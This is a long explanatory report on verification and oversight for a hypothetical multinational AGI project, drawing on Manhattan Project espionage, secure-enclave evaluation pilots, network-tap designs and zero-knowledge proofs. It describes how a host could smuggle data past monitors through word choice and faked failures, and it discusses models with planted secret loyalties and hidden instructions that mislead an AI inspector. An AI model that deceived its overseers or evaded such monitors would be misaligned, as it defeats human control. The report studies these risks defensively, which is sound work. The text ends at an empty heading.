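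Engel's experience shows that overseers can use their control of the budget to get into a secret site they have no right to enter. But the congressmen could learn from a guided tour only whether the factories existed and looked worth their cost, and they could not judge the science.

Even Stimson knew less about the project than his position suggests. In *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, from Voices of the Manhattan Project, Groves recalled that he didn't tell Stimson engineers were failing to develop a vital part of one uranium plant. An aide may have told Stimson some of what Groves was doing, but Groves said he made no report on the state of the project. He thought nobody in Stimson's position "should have allowed me to go freewheeling".

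### Klaus Fuchs and the scientists at the centre

Klaus Fuchs was a German communist who had fled to Britain in 1933. He joined the project with a team of British scientists. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a congressional report, found that the Americans had accepted Britain's word that he could be trusted and had made no further inquiries. At Columbia University he was one of three Britons with complete access to the research on gaseous diffusion, which became the main American method of enriching uranium. In August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos to work on the bomb. He therefore learned about both making the material and designing the weapon, the two problems the Soviet Union had to solve.

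Los Alamos restricted the sharing of information among its staff less than the factories did. According to the Nuclear Museum, Oppenheimer insisted that the laboratory's scientists needed weekly meetings to solve their hardest problems. The London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs* says that Oppenheimer included Fuchs in discussions of every aspect of the work, so Fuchs knew more than most of his colleagues. David Greenglass, an American soldier in the machine shop, also learned far more than his duties required and passed it to the Soviet Union.

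Fuchs gave what he knew to a courier, Harry Gold. *Klaus Fuchs*, by Britain's domestic security service, MI5, says that investigators identified him only in 1949, with the help of decrypted Soviet messages. MI5 had reviewed his record after the war and found nothing incriminating. During the war, American officers caught people passing secrets from laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago, but they didn't learn of the spying at Los Alamos until after the war. Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, quotes the project's internal history, written in 1944, which claimed that prompt action had prevented any substantial loss.

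The Joint Committee estimated that Fuchs, Greenglass and two others advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months, although it had no proof that one of them had spied before he defected. Szilard estimated that compartments set the Americans back 18 months. Both figures are guesses, but if they are roughly right, compartments slowed the American project about as much as the spies who got past them sped up the Soviet one.

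The case gives good reason to doubt that compartments will protect a project's central group. Its members must share problems to solve them, and they may be too valuable to exclude. Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance despite his past communist associations, and later wrote that no agency concerned only with military security would have approved it. An AI project would have a similar group who know how the data, code and tests fit together, and a foreign intelligence service would look for them first.

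The Fuchs case also shows how one member's mistake can hurt the others. The UK government history blog's *What's the Context?* (2020) reports that Britain, the United States and Canada suspended their atomic talks when Fuchs was arrested, although the wider alliance survived. Members of a joint project should probably agree in advance on what happens if one of them turns out to have sent a spy, because otherwise they may decide in anger.

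Compartments may still have helped. Most workers knew too little to give away the bomb's design, and without compartments the Soviet Union might have learned more, or learned it sooner. The Federation of American Scientists article *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* reports that most of the leaks were apparently inadvertent. Compartments are well suited to limiting the damage from careless talk. The project also found no German espionage, but that is weak evidence that there was none, because the project missed the Soviet spying at Los Alamos.

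The case also doesn't show that oversight would have been dangerous. The committee blamed three scientists and a machinist. The legislators may have been reliable, but they knew too few technical secrets for their record to settle the matter. A stolen AI model would also be useful sooner than a stolen bomb design. The Soviet Union still had to produce the fissile material, while a thief with enough chips could run the model at once.

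### Briefing a few legislators

*Title 10, §119* of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Defense to report to Congress's defence committees by 1 March each year on special access programmes, which restrict access more tightly than their classification alone requires. A new programme can't start until the committees have known about it for 30 days. The secretary may leave out details whose disclosure would harm national security, but must then give them, with reasons for the omission, to the chairman and senior minority-party member of each committee, about a dozen people at most.

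This improves on the Manhattan Project, which briefed its first three House leaders about 20 months after the Army took over, and did so because it needed money. Including the minority party also makes it harder for a government to tell only its political allies. But a separate section of the U.S. Code lets the official responsible for nuclear security programmes waive the notice and the 30-day wait, again by informing the senior members.

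The people briefed still depend on the department to describe its programmes honestly. They could ask why testing took 8 million chip-hours only if someone had given them the figure. A duty to report therefore works best when it specifies what the department must report, such as the register of compartments and the totals from each one.

Every legislator who receives a briefing is a new target for spies. If five countries ran the project and each briefed a dozen legislators, that would add 60 targets. Most of them would need to know what the project was doing and whether it had broken a rule, but they would not need the weights or the training methods. Even the information they did need would be useful to a rival.

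### Auditors who can cross the walls

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government has brought AGI development into one project. She recommends a stronger check, an internal audit team that examines how the whole project manages its risks. The team would check that staff follow the safety rules and would also look for dangers the rules miss. A separate team would estimate the risk at each stage of a model's development, because people who manage a risk have an incentive to play it down.

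The project could be audited by a special inspector general, like the one the United States created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. Inspectors general are watchdogs inside federal agencies. By law they can see agency records, issue subpoenas and receive complaints from whistleblowers. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that few people have experience of both auditing and AI. Nobody has tried this arrangement on an AGI project. An American inspector's legal powers would not bind a joint project's other members, so the members would need to create an equivalent office by treaty.

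An audit team with access to every compartment could catch both violations in the worked example. Of all the remedies, it would also create the most valuable new target. If five leaders already see everything, and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking in a given year, the yearly chance of losing all four compartments is about 5 per cent. Adding five auditors with the same access and the same chance of leaking would raise it to about 10 per cent.

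The project could reduce the extra risk by assigning each auditor to one compartment, so that a spy among them would usually learn only one part of the project. A chief auditor would receive the register, the totals and any suspicions, but would read the underlying secrets only when something seemed inconsistent. Unlike the three national teams, these auditors would all report to one person who could compare their results. Two auditors from different member states should probably read each compartment, so that neither could hide a finding on a government's behalf.

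### Two signatures, one objection

Two-person approval adds less exposure. After Edward Snowden leaked files from the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency began to require two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks and decisions about sensitive data, its former chief risk officer told AI Frontiers. It also introduced independent audits to check for breaches of its security rules. If two people each had a 1 per cent chance of approving a forbidden transfer, and their choices were independent, the chance that both would approve it would be 1 in 10,000.

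Two signatures on a request would not be independent if the same boss had ordered both people to sign. A joint project could require the signatures to come from different member states, so that a government that wanted a forbidden run would need help from someone working for another government. But the second person would have to understand the request, and may need access to a compartment that the first person's government would rather keep to itself. If both people already work in that compartment, the rule doesn't give thieves anyone new to target.

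Stopping a dangerous run should take fewer people than starting one. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that any member of the technical staff should be able to halt training immediately, but that extending the pause should require approval from increasingly senior officials. She accepts that a saboteur could abuse this power, but the need for senior approval limits how long one person could delay the work, and the power to halt training would give a spy no new secrets.

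### Protecting people who complain

A worker in one compartment may be the only person outside the leadership to see a violation, but she may not recognise it. An engineer in the worked example might notice that a "testing" job looked like training, without knowing whether the project had declared it. She needs to be able to ask somebody who can compare her account with the rest of the project.

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a formal dissent channel that must resolve complaints instead of just recording them. It would copy a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission process in which a three-person panel reviews technical disagreements. Complainants could have a surrogate speak for them to keep their names secret, and they could appeal. The Manhattan Project had an advisory panel of four physicists, but its advice was not binding, and many scientists disagreed with its support for using the bomb against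 Japan.

Anonymity is hard to keep inside a small compartment. If only six people know about a training run, management can guess who reported it. People who report concerns therefore need legal protection, and Hastings-Woodhouse finds gaps in it. American law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but such a danger may be hard to prove when experts disagree about AI risks. Nobody has tested whether the law covers complaints made through dissent channels. She points to a proposal that would protect anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

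In his essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo writes that if a company hid its AGI from the president, a whistleblower might persuade the White House to intervene. If the president already knew and approved, he would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. A whistleblower in a joint project could also turn to other member governments, since some may not know about the violation. But an engineer who takes secrets to a foreign government looks like a spy, so the members would have to name a joint office in advance and agree that reporting to it is lawful.

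That office would become a target because its files would contain secrets from several compartments and the names of unhappy staff, whom a foreign intelligence service might try to recruit. The office could reduce this risk by asking complainants to identify the relevant records instead of copying them, and by leaving the complainants' names with the surrogate.

### Publishing the record later

Some facts that are dangerous today will be harmless in a few years. Members could agree to publish them on a fixed schedule, for example by releasing vote results after one year and training methods once they are obsolete. Officials who expected their decisions to become public would have more reason to follow the rules. Cryptographic commitments would guard the records against later changes, but they can't show that an entry was true when it was made.

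American law already allows short delays in publishing oversight reports. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the Pentagon's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and within 60 days the public gets a version without material that could threaten national security. Delays can be much longer when officials decide case by case. The government didn't finish releasing the Manhattan Project's official history until 2014.

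Publishing the record later doesn't give anyone early access to the secrets, but someone has to keep all of it until then. If the project kept it in one archive, a thief could take material from every compartment at once. Instead, each compartment could keep its own records, and several members could hold cryptographic fingerprints of them. Even publishing quickly would do little about a secret loyalty in a model, because whoever benefited from it could use it before the record came out.

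## Secure enclaves and other ways to check a claim without seeing the secret

Inspectors, auditors and whistleblowers can repeat what they have seen. A joint AI project could have a machine check its secret records and report to overseers only whether the project had kept a rule. If that worked, a member could check the training data for planted examples without any of its officials reading the data. Engineers have worked on this idea for nuclear warheads for decades and began testing it on AI models in 2024.

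### Proving that a warhead is real

When a state promises to dismantle warheads, inspectors may want to check that the objects it hands over are warheads and not dummies. Radiation measurements could confirm this, but they would also reveal how the state builds its weapons. An information barrier avoids this by using a computer in a closed box to analyse the measurements and show the inspector only a pass or a fail.

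*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes two systems for checking a claim without seeing the secret. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect. TRIS uses custom hardware built only to analyse a compressed radiation spectrum.

The warhead's owner may reasonably fear that the box secretly stores the measurements, and the inspectors may reasonably fear that it approves everything it measures. According to Cankaya, researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust for this purpose, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

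In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed in *Nature* a way to check that a nuclear warhead is genuine without ever recording its secret design. They borrowed from cryptography the zero-knowledge proof, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The inspectors first need one warhead they accept as genuine, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile. The two sides then send neutrons through it onto an array of detectors, and do the same with the object under test. An ordinary image would show the design, so the owner secretly preloads each detector with a count that a genuine warhead will bring up to an agreed total.

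Suppose the agreed total is 1,000, and a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through at one point and 700 at another. The owner preloads the first detector with 700 and the second with 300, so both finish at 1,000. The inspectors see a uniform image that contains nothing about the design. If a dummy lets 500 neutrons through at the first point, that detector finishes at 1,200 and the inspectors detect the fraud. Neutron counts vary by chance, so the test has to allow a margin.

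The owner could still cheat by preloading the detectors to suit the dummy. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set goes behind the genuine warhead. An owner who has prepared one set for a dummy escapes detection half the time in one round, but only 1 time in 32 over five rounds.

The scheme requires a genuine warhead for comparison. A joint project can make a similar comparison by matching the fingerprints of the tested and deployed models. Most other claims about AI have no such reference to compare against. Checking whether a training run obeyed the rules, for example, requires a computer that both sides trust to process the run's records.

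### A secret test inside an enclave

Auditors often have secrets of their own. If the project saw an auditor's questions in advance, it could train the model to answer them. A member state's questions about biological weapons might also be classified. An auditor who sends questions through a developer's ordinary interface reveals them to the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect auditors' secrets particularly poorly.

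A secure enclave is a protected computing environment that encrypts whatever it holds in memory, so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how a developer and an auditor can use one to run a secret test on a secret model:

1. The two sides agree on the test, and one of them starts an enclave, for example on a rented cloud computer. Whoever starts it can switch it off but gets no other special powers.
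2. The enclave produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running. Each side checks this before sending anything secret.
3. If their code has to fit together closely, each side can supply a fake model or a fake test for the other to practise on.
4. The developer sends in the weights and the auditor sends in the questions, over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave. Nothing runs until both have approved the code.
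5. The enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed result, such as an overall score. It then shuts down and destroys the key to its memory.

To sign the attestation, the chip uses a key it creates from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. The manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the signature. As the enclave starts up, each layer of software takes a fingerprint of the next before handing over control, and the chip signs all the fingerprints. Each side also supplies a fresh random number for the chip to include in the attestation, so that nobody can pass off an old one as new.

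A fingerprint is useful only if the two sides know which software it belongs to. Trask and colleagues therefore want most of the software to be public, and built so that anyone who rebuilds it gets an identical copy. An auditor can then calculate the expected fingerprint independently.

The project may want to hide some of its own code too, because the code that runs a model can reveal unpublished methods. But the auditor won't approve hidden code that might leak the test questions. The proposed compromise lets each side black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data over a network. The auditor doesn't learn the project's methods but can be fairly confident that the code won't leak the questions.

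The attestation does not show that the developer uploaded the right model, so a dishonest project could submit a harmless version, pass the test and deploy a different one. The enclave would also have to release a fingerprint of the weights it tested, for overseers to match with the model in use. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting hosted by the research organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, describes proving which model is running as achievable with current methods. Anthropic has promised a prototype that signs a model's outputs so that others can trace them to particular weights.

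### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for sharing private data, ran the first pilot in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of a secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of a secret test.

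The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest agreeing on the computation and approving it. The participants found the technical detail difficult and suggested an indicator as simple as the padlock that web browsers show for a secure connection. The pilot did not hide the model's architecture from the researcher, and nobody had a real secret at stake.

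The second pilot used real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced it for Google DeepMind in August. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, on unpublished questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own private questions, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

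The pilot shows that a large developer will put valuable weights into such a system, but it was an easier case than a joint project would be. It ran on a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A one-terabyte model would need at least 13 of them just to hold its weights. The *AViD Workshop 2026* summary says that current enclaves are typically unsuited to running the largest models or to large-scale training. Linking many enclaves also creates new ways for information to leak, such as through the timing of messages between chips.

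Google also owned the model and the cloud computers, so the evaluators had to trust that the chip manufacturers would not help Google read their questions, and that Google would not attack the hardware in its own buildings. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that the pilot fell short of its full design. Most of the people who wrote the technical report work for Google or OpenMined, so an independent attempt to break the system would be more persuasive than another successful run.

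NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces a research agreement between OpenMined and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US body that tests unreleased models. If a joint project adopted such secure evaluations, members could keep their most sensitive test questions from the host and one another.

### A record of what the chips did

An enclave test covers one model for a short time and shows nothing about the rest of the data centre. Cankaya proposes a way to check everything else. He calls it a working draft and asks readers to find its mistakes. The design assumes that the prover and the verifier are rival states with the best hackers in the world, and that neither trusts complex chips from the other. It would work as follows:

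1. Devices called network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI chips. They send the verifier a commitment to each batch, while the traffic itself stays with the prover.
2. The prover keeps a list of what each batch contained, such as the answer to a particular request.
3. At any later time, the verifier picks commitments at random and asks for the records behind them.
4. The prover puts those records into an isolated group of computers inside its own data centre. If a record is missing or doesn't match its commitment, the prover has failed the check.
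5. The computers rerun the declared work to see whether it produces the recorded output, and check it against the rules. They might check that the model is on a list of permitted models, for example.
6. They release a short answer in an agreed form, and both sides see exactly what leaves.

The isolated computers form at least three small clusters, with one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The clusters use different parts and software but receive the same records. An answer is released only if every cluster produces the same one. If the verifier had rigged its cluster to hide a stolen secret in the answer, the other clusters' answers would differ and none would be released.

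Both sides still have to trust the equipment that copies and directs signals, so the design uses simple optical parts. A basic fibre splitter, for instance, is two strands of glass fused together, which either side can examine under a microscope. The prover can use one to watch everything the verifier's devices send.

The prover also needs to know that the verifier's computers keep nothing afterwards. One method is to fill a computer's memory with random data and then ask for randomly chosen pieces of it back. A computer that had kept a secret file would not have room for all the random data. Cankaya estimates this would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for disks.

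Rerunning AI work exactly is hard because computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change a model's output. The prover would have to record the type of chip, the software versions, how it split the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya has reproduced this arithmetic exactly for a small open model, but his software is slow.

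This design would be easier for a joint project to adopt than for two rival states, because the project could install the taps before the data centre opened. SL5 already requires guards and controlled entry, and commitments are small enough to pass through a tight limit on outgoing data. The members could also re-examine old records with better software, so a host that broke the rules would risk being caught later by methods that don't exist yet.

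This would require the project to keep a detailed archive of its work, including members' requests, for as long as anyone might want to check it, and that archive would be very useful to a spy. The taps are also better suited to running a finished model than to training one. A few hundred chips can run a model as a self-contained group with modest traffic across its boundary. Training can link a whole data centre, so the taps would have to surround all of it or handle much heavier traffic inside.

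### How much 300 random checks can show

The verifier needs to check only a small sample. If a share p of the records is false, and a check always recognises a false record, the chance that n random checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the records are false, each check has a 99 per cent chance of missing a false record. The chance that all 300 checks miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, so the verifier finds at least one false record about 95 per cent of the time. The size of the data centre hardly matters, because the calculation depends on the share of false records and the number of checks.

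| Random checks | Chance of finding a 1% share of false records | Chance of finding a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. If about 11,000 checks turned up no violations, a verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of that day's requests broke the rules. That limit would still allow nearly 5 million forbidden requests.

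If an intelligence service in the host state instead asked the model 1,000 forbidden questions a day, the same 11,000 checks would have about a 0.06 per cent chance of catching at least one of them on a given day, and about a 21 per cent chance over a year. Random sampling is therefore a good way to find a large hidden operation, but it is likely to miss a few dangerous requests.

Even a modest chance of detection may deter a host that wants to stay in the project. Cankaya borrows from cryptography the idea of a "covert adversary", someone who will cheat only if nobody is likely to notice. Such an adversary won't cheat when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If the host would lose ten times as much from expulsion as it could gain by cheating, a detection chance above 10 per cent is enough. Deterrence fails if cheating would give the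 host such a large lead that it no longer needed its partners.

A check may also fail when no one has cheated. A faulty chip or a software error can produce a mismatch, and a host that did cheat can blame a malfunction. If members treated every mismatch as cheating, the project would soon break up. Before they rely on the system, they need to measure how often equipment fails without tampering and agree on how to investigate mismatches.

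### Proofs that need no trusted computer

Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the isolated computers. The prover would use its own machines to produce a mathematical proof that a particular model gave a particular output, and the verifier would check the proof without seeing the weights. Nobody would have to put secret records into a machine that a rival had built.

The proofs take a lot of computing. Cankaya cites the zkLLM system, which needed 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a chip could produce about 108 proofs a day, so three chips could provide the 300 checks in the example above. He estimates that a model 100 times larger would need about ten times as much computing per proof, or 28 chips for the same number of checks. The cost of 28 chips would be negligible for a frontier project, but the estimate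 assumes that the method scales to models far larger than any it has handled.

The standard methods also make the model's architecture public, which a frontier developer would not accept. Researchers have hidden the architecture of some simpler models. No one has yet solved how to reproduce a large model's rounding errors exactly inside a proof. Speakers at the *AViD Workshop 2026* thought it increasingly plausible that proofs would be fast enough to keep up with a frontier model in the coming years.

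### What a host could smuggle past the taps

The taps would help little if the host could hide forbidden results in permitted traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway designed to prevent this. It would sit where a data centre connects to the outside world and compute the commitments. It would also overwrite the parts of each packet that a sender could use for a hidden message, and send packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carried as little information as possible.

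Some of the overwritten values have to be random for security reasons, and whoever chose them could hide a message in them. To prevent this, the prover and the verifier each commit to a random number before revealing it, and the gateway combines the two numbers so that neither party can control the result.

Cankaya and colleagues also estimate how much could still get out. Their main worry is the model's own answers. A checker that tolerates small rounding differences leaves the host some freedom to choose between words, which could carry about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden channel would carry

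200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that speed, a one-terabyte model would leak in under three days, compared with about 93 days under the one-megabit limit discussed earlier. This is the worst case, in which every chip is busy and the host controls every answer. Exact reruns could cut the channel's capacity to nearly zero, so accurate record-keeping helps protect the weights as well as aiding oversight.

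A host could also send messages by faking hardware failures and choosing when each one cuts off an answer. At normal failure rates, this would carry only about a thousand bits a day, which is too little to steal a model but enough to send out the result of a secret calculation. The gateway monitors only the boundary, so finding the calculation would require other checks inside the data centre.

Nobody had built the gateway when the paper appeared. Engineers have built packet-cleaning devices that handle 100 gigabits per second, a typical speed for such a link, but those devices had to satisfy only one owner. The design also assumes that the data centre cannot communicate any other way, such as through radio signals or changes in its power use. Guards and shielding would have to prevent this.

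### The six layers and which of them exist

No single method covers every way to cheat. Baker and colleagues drew on published work and 18 expert interviews to describe six "layers" of verification that states could combine. They think a full version of each layer could verify compliance by itself. The table lists the layers and the stage each had reached by 2026.

| Layer | What it would contribute | Stage |
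|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record their own activity for confidential analysis | Basic versions are on sale; versions that rival states could trust are not |
| Network taps | Overseers compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Designs and some components exist, but no proven system |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signs show how hard the chips are working | Early experiments |
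| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Could start soon, given legal protection |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent answers may expose a violation | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages may reveal hidden sites | Already in use |

The three layers that rely on people are the most ready, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The three technical layers could give stronger assurance, though Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until engineers make substantial progress. The researchers outlined a plausible answer to every engineering problem they identified, but most of those answers still need testing.

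Analog sensors, such as power meters, take cruder measurements than traffic monitors and reveal much less, which is useful where members fear spying by one another. Suppose a project declares work that should use 80 per cent of its chips' capacity, but the power meters suggest that the chips are working at 95 per cent. The gap is a reason to investigate, although the same amount of electricity can support different amounts of computing, depending on the task and the chips' settings.

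*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how tightly a verifier can limit hidden work by measuring power draw. A verifier that only measures power and checks the numerical precision of the declared work gets a loose limit. It can tighten the limit by rerunning the declared work on its own chips and confirming how fast the project's chips run. Someone would still have to show the verifier the declared work or let a trusted machine rerun it.

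Several layers of checks should catch more than a single layer would, unless they all fail together. Chips, taps and sensors would all sit in the same building, and a host that corrupted the guards might be able to defeat all three. Members should want some evidence from sources outside the host's control, such as their own intelligence or their own nationals on the staff.

None of the equipment would help with a site the members don't know about. Only chip accounts, intelligence or a whistleblower could reveal such a site.

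### How much a series of yes-or-no answers reveals

A pass-or-fail answer reveals at most one bit of information, but a member could learn a secret by asking many questions. If a member may ask whether a training run used more than a given number of chip-hours, and may choose the number, it can halve the remaining range with each question. After 20 questions, it would know the true figure to within about a millionth of the original range. A 100-character line of code takes up 800 bits in a common encoding, so a member that could ask anything about the code could reconstruct the line with 800 yes-or-no questions.

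In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin found that doubling the information in each response roughly halved the number of queries an attacker needed across seven AI models. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) mathematically analyzes a method in which AI systems argue and question one another to help someone judge an answer. It similarly concludes that even an accurate exchange can gradually disclose a lot of hidden information, and it recommends measuring the total disclosure, including what people can learn when a check stops early.

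In Cankaya's design, a rigged cluster can stop a check early and block its answer by disagreeing with the other clusters. Each blocked answer can signal one bit to the verifier. He would set a limit on such faults and investigate once they exceed it.

A joint project could fix its questions in advance and limit their number. The limit would have to apply to all members combined, since five members with 100 questions each could pool 500 answers. But fixed questions are easier for a dishonest host to prepare for, and they don't help an overseer who develops a new suspicion. The members might keep a small reserve of unplanned questions and let a member use one only if another member agrees it is reasonable.

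Researchers have only begun to measure these leaks in AI verification, in work such as the six-task experiments that Daley cites.

### Who makes the hardware

An enclave protects its users as long as the company that runs the computer and the company that made the chip don't collude. Trask and colleagues consider this a reasonable assumption for commercial tests, but it is much less reasonable for a joint project. If the United States hosted the project on American-designed chips, its government might be able to pressure both companies, and the other members would be relying on the enclave to protect them from that same government.

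Publishing the designs would only partly help. The lowest layers of an enclave's software are closed, so users have to trust the manufacturer. Even if the design were public, a factory could alter the chips. Cankaya cites research in which engineers sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits. The change was barely detectable even with an electron microscope.

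Enclaves have other weaknesses. Researchers have extracted secrets from earlier generations by measuring side effects of a computation, such as its timing, or by deliberately causing errors. Manufacturers have fixed many of these flaws, but users can't know how many remain. Commercial enclaves also offer limited protection against a skilled attacker who has physical access to the hardware, and the host of a joint project would have the hardware in its own building for years.

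Cankaya's three clusters address distrust between states better, because each member can rely on a machine from its own supplier. However, a cluster built by a suspected member would process the project's most secret records inside the project's own building, and a leak of even a few bits could matter. Few members could build a suitable cluster entirely from domestic parts, so the project might have to let several smaller members share one, which would again require trusting a partner.

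Enclaves may still be good enough for tests in which a leak would do limited harm, such as a member's questions about dangerous chemistry. The members should probably not rely on them alone to protect the weights from the state that controls the building.

### Questions that a pass or a fail can't settle

A machine can check whether a model is on the permitted list, but people first have to decide whether it belongs there, and that depends on how much risk they will accept. As with any safety case, they also have to judge whether a test covers the real danger.

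Some rules require judgement about individual uses. A request about a virus might come from a vaccine researcher or a weapons programme, and a keyword search can't distinguish the two. Cankaya suggests letting an AI inspector read the records inside the isolated computers. He cites a protocol in which the inspector may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so each answer carries at most two bits. But a record could contain hidden instructions meant to mislead the inspector, and members would have to agree on who trained it. An inspector with a secret loyalty could also conceal a secret loyalty in the model it inspects.

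*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives an example of a claim that computation alone can't verify. An AI system designs a drug and predicts how it will behave, and a possible business partner wants to confirm the prediction. The partner could test a sample in a laboratory, but could also analyse it to discover the secret molecule. A joint project would have the same problem whenever checking its model's work meant making or testing something the model had designed.

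Secret loyalties are the hardest of the six claims to check in this way. The isolated computers could confirm that the project used the training data it had committed to, and an AI monitor could search that data for planted examples without showing the data to anyone. This would remove much of the reason to keep overseers away from the data. But Cankaya lists detecting such hidden behaviour as an open problem. A "pass" would mean only that the monitor had found nothing. To judge how far to rely on a pass, members would need to know which methods the monitor used and how often it had missed loyalties planted as a test.

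## How much of the project's research the public could see

A joint AI project has to decide who can see the evidence needed to judge whether its safety tests cover the real danger. It could admit a few inspectors, consult experts in every member state, or publish its research. The most detailed comparison of these options accompanies the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had earlier argued against building AGI in secret. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries.

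Under the plan, companies would keep their own data centres and the American and Chinese governments would monitor them, so there would be no joint project. But the group had to decide what may leave a guarded building, and a joint project would face the same decision. The plan compares four regimes, none of which would publish the weights: publishing nearly all research, releasing filtered reports, releasing no methods at all, and banning research that needs a lot of computing. Each has to let the two governments check one another without relying on trust, keep the weights safe from hostile states, and let the public use frontier models.

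### Publishing everything except the weights

The group favours the first regime, "total research transparency". It would separate research data centres, which train models and run experiments, from service data centres, which only run approved models for users. Each research centre would sort its information into three databases:

- The opaque internal database holds the weights, the activity inside the models, some of the training data and some of the training settings. Nobody can read it directly, including the company's own researchers.
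- The transparent internal database holds everything else, such as code, prompts and the models' written reasoning. People outside the building can't browse it, but they can ask for anything in it.
- The transparent public database records whatever enters or leaves the centre, including researchers' activities and outsiders' requests.

Members of the public could also buy computing time inside the centre. They could run experiments on a half-trained model, as the company's researchers do, or ask an AI system to search the internal records and write a short report. Anyone with the skill could therefore judge a safety case, and the companies would be publishing nearly all their methods.

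The group thinks this would almost eliminate secret loyalties, since monitors would track every step of training and publish the record. That claim seems too strong, because some of the training data would be in the database that nobody can read. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, the training data was the best place to look for a planted loyalty. An AI monitor could search the hidden part, but the public would then have to trust the monitor.

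### 11.6 days for the weights, milliseconds for a method

Everything that outsiders request would have to fit within a research centre's outgoing data limit of about one megabyte a second. People would bid for shares of that capacity in a continuous auction. A copy of all outgoing data would go to a free public database, so everyone could read the data that any bidder had paid for.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a million megabytes. Sending it out would take

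1,000,000 MB ÷ 1 MB per second = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

This limit is eight times looser than the one-megabit limit in the earlier example, so stealing the weights would take 11.6 days instead of 93. The thief would still need the whole channel for that time and would have to outbid everyone else for it in public. A thief who disguised the weights as ordinary traffic and used 1 per cent of the channel would need more than three years. However, an accomplice could collect the stolen data from the public database without ever contacting the thief.

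A 5,000-character description of a training method would leave in five thousandths of a second. RAND mentions training systems that take tens of thousands of lines of code, but even 50,000 lines of 40 characters each would leave in two seconds.

A tighter speed limit would not solve this. At a thousandth of the speed, sending out the weights would take almost 32 years, but sending out the short description would still take only five seconds. To delay the description for a year, the centre would have to limit outgoing data to one character every 105 minutes, and no auditor could send a useful report at that rate. A speed limit can protect the weights but not the project's methods, so the project also has to control what people read, remember and say.

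The limit also doesn't apply to finished models being sent to the service centres, because the files are so large that they need a fast connection. The service centres would accept any request but let out only verified answers from the model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays called for much tighter secrecy, thinks security at the sites serving a model needs to be as strict as at the sites that train it.

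### Filtered reports, sealed laboratories and a ban

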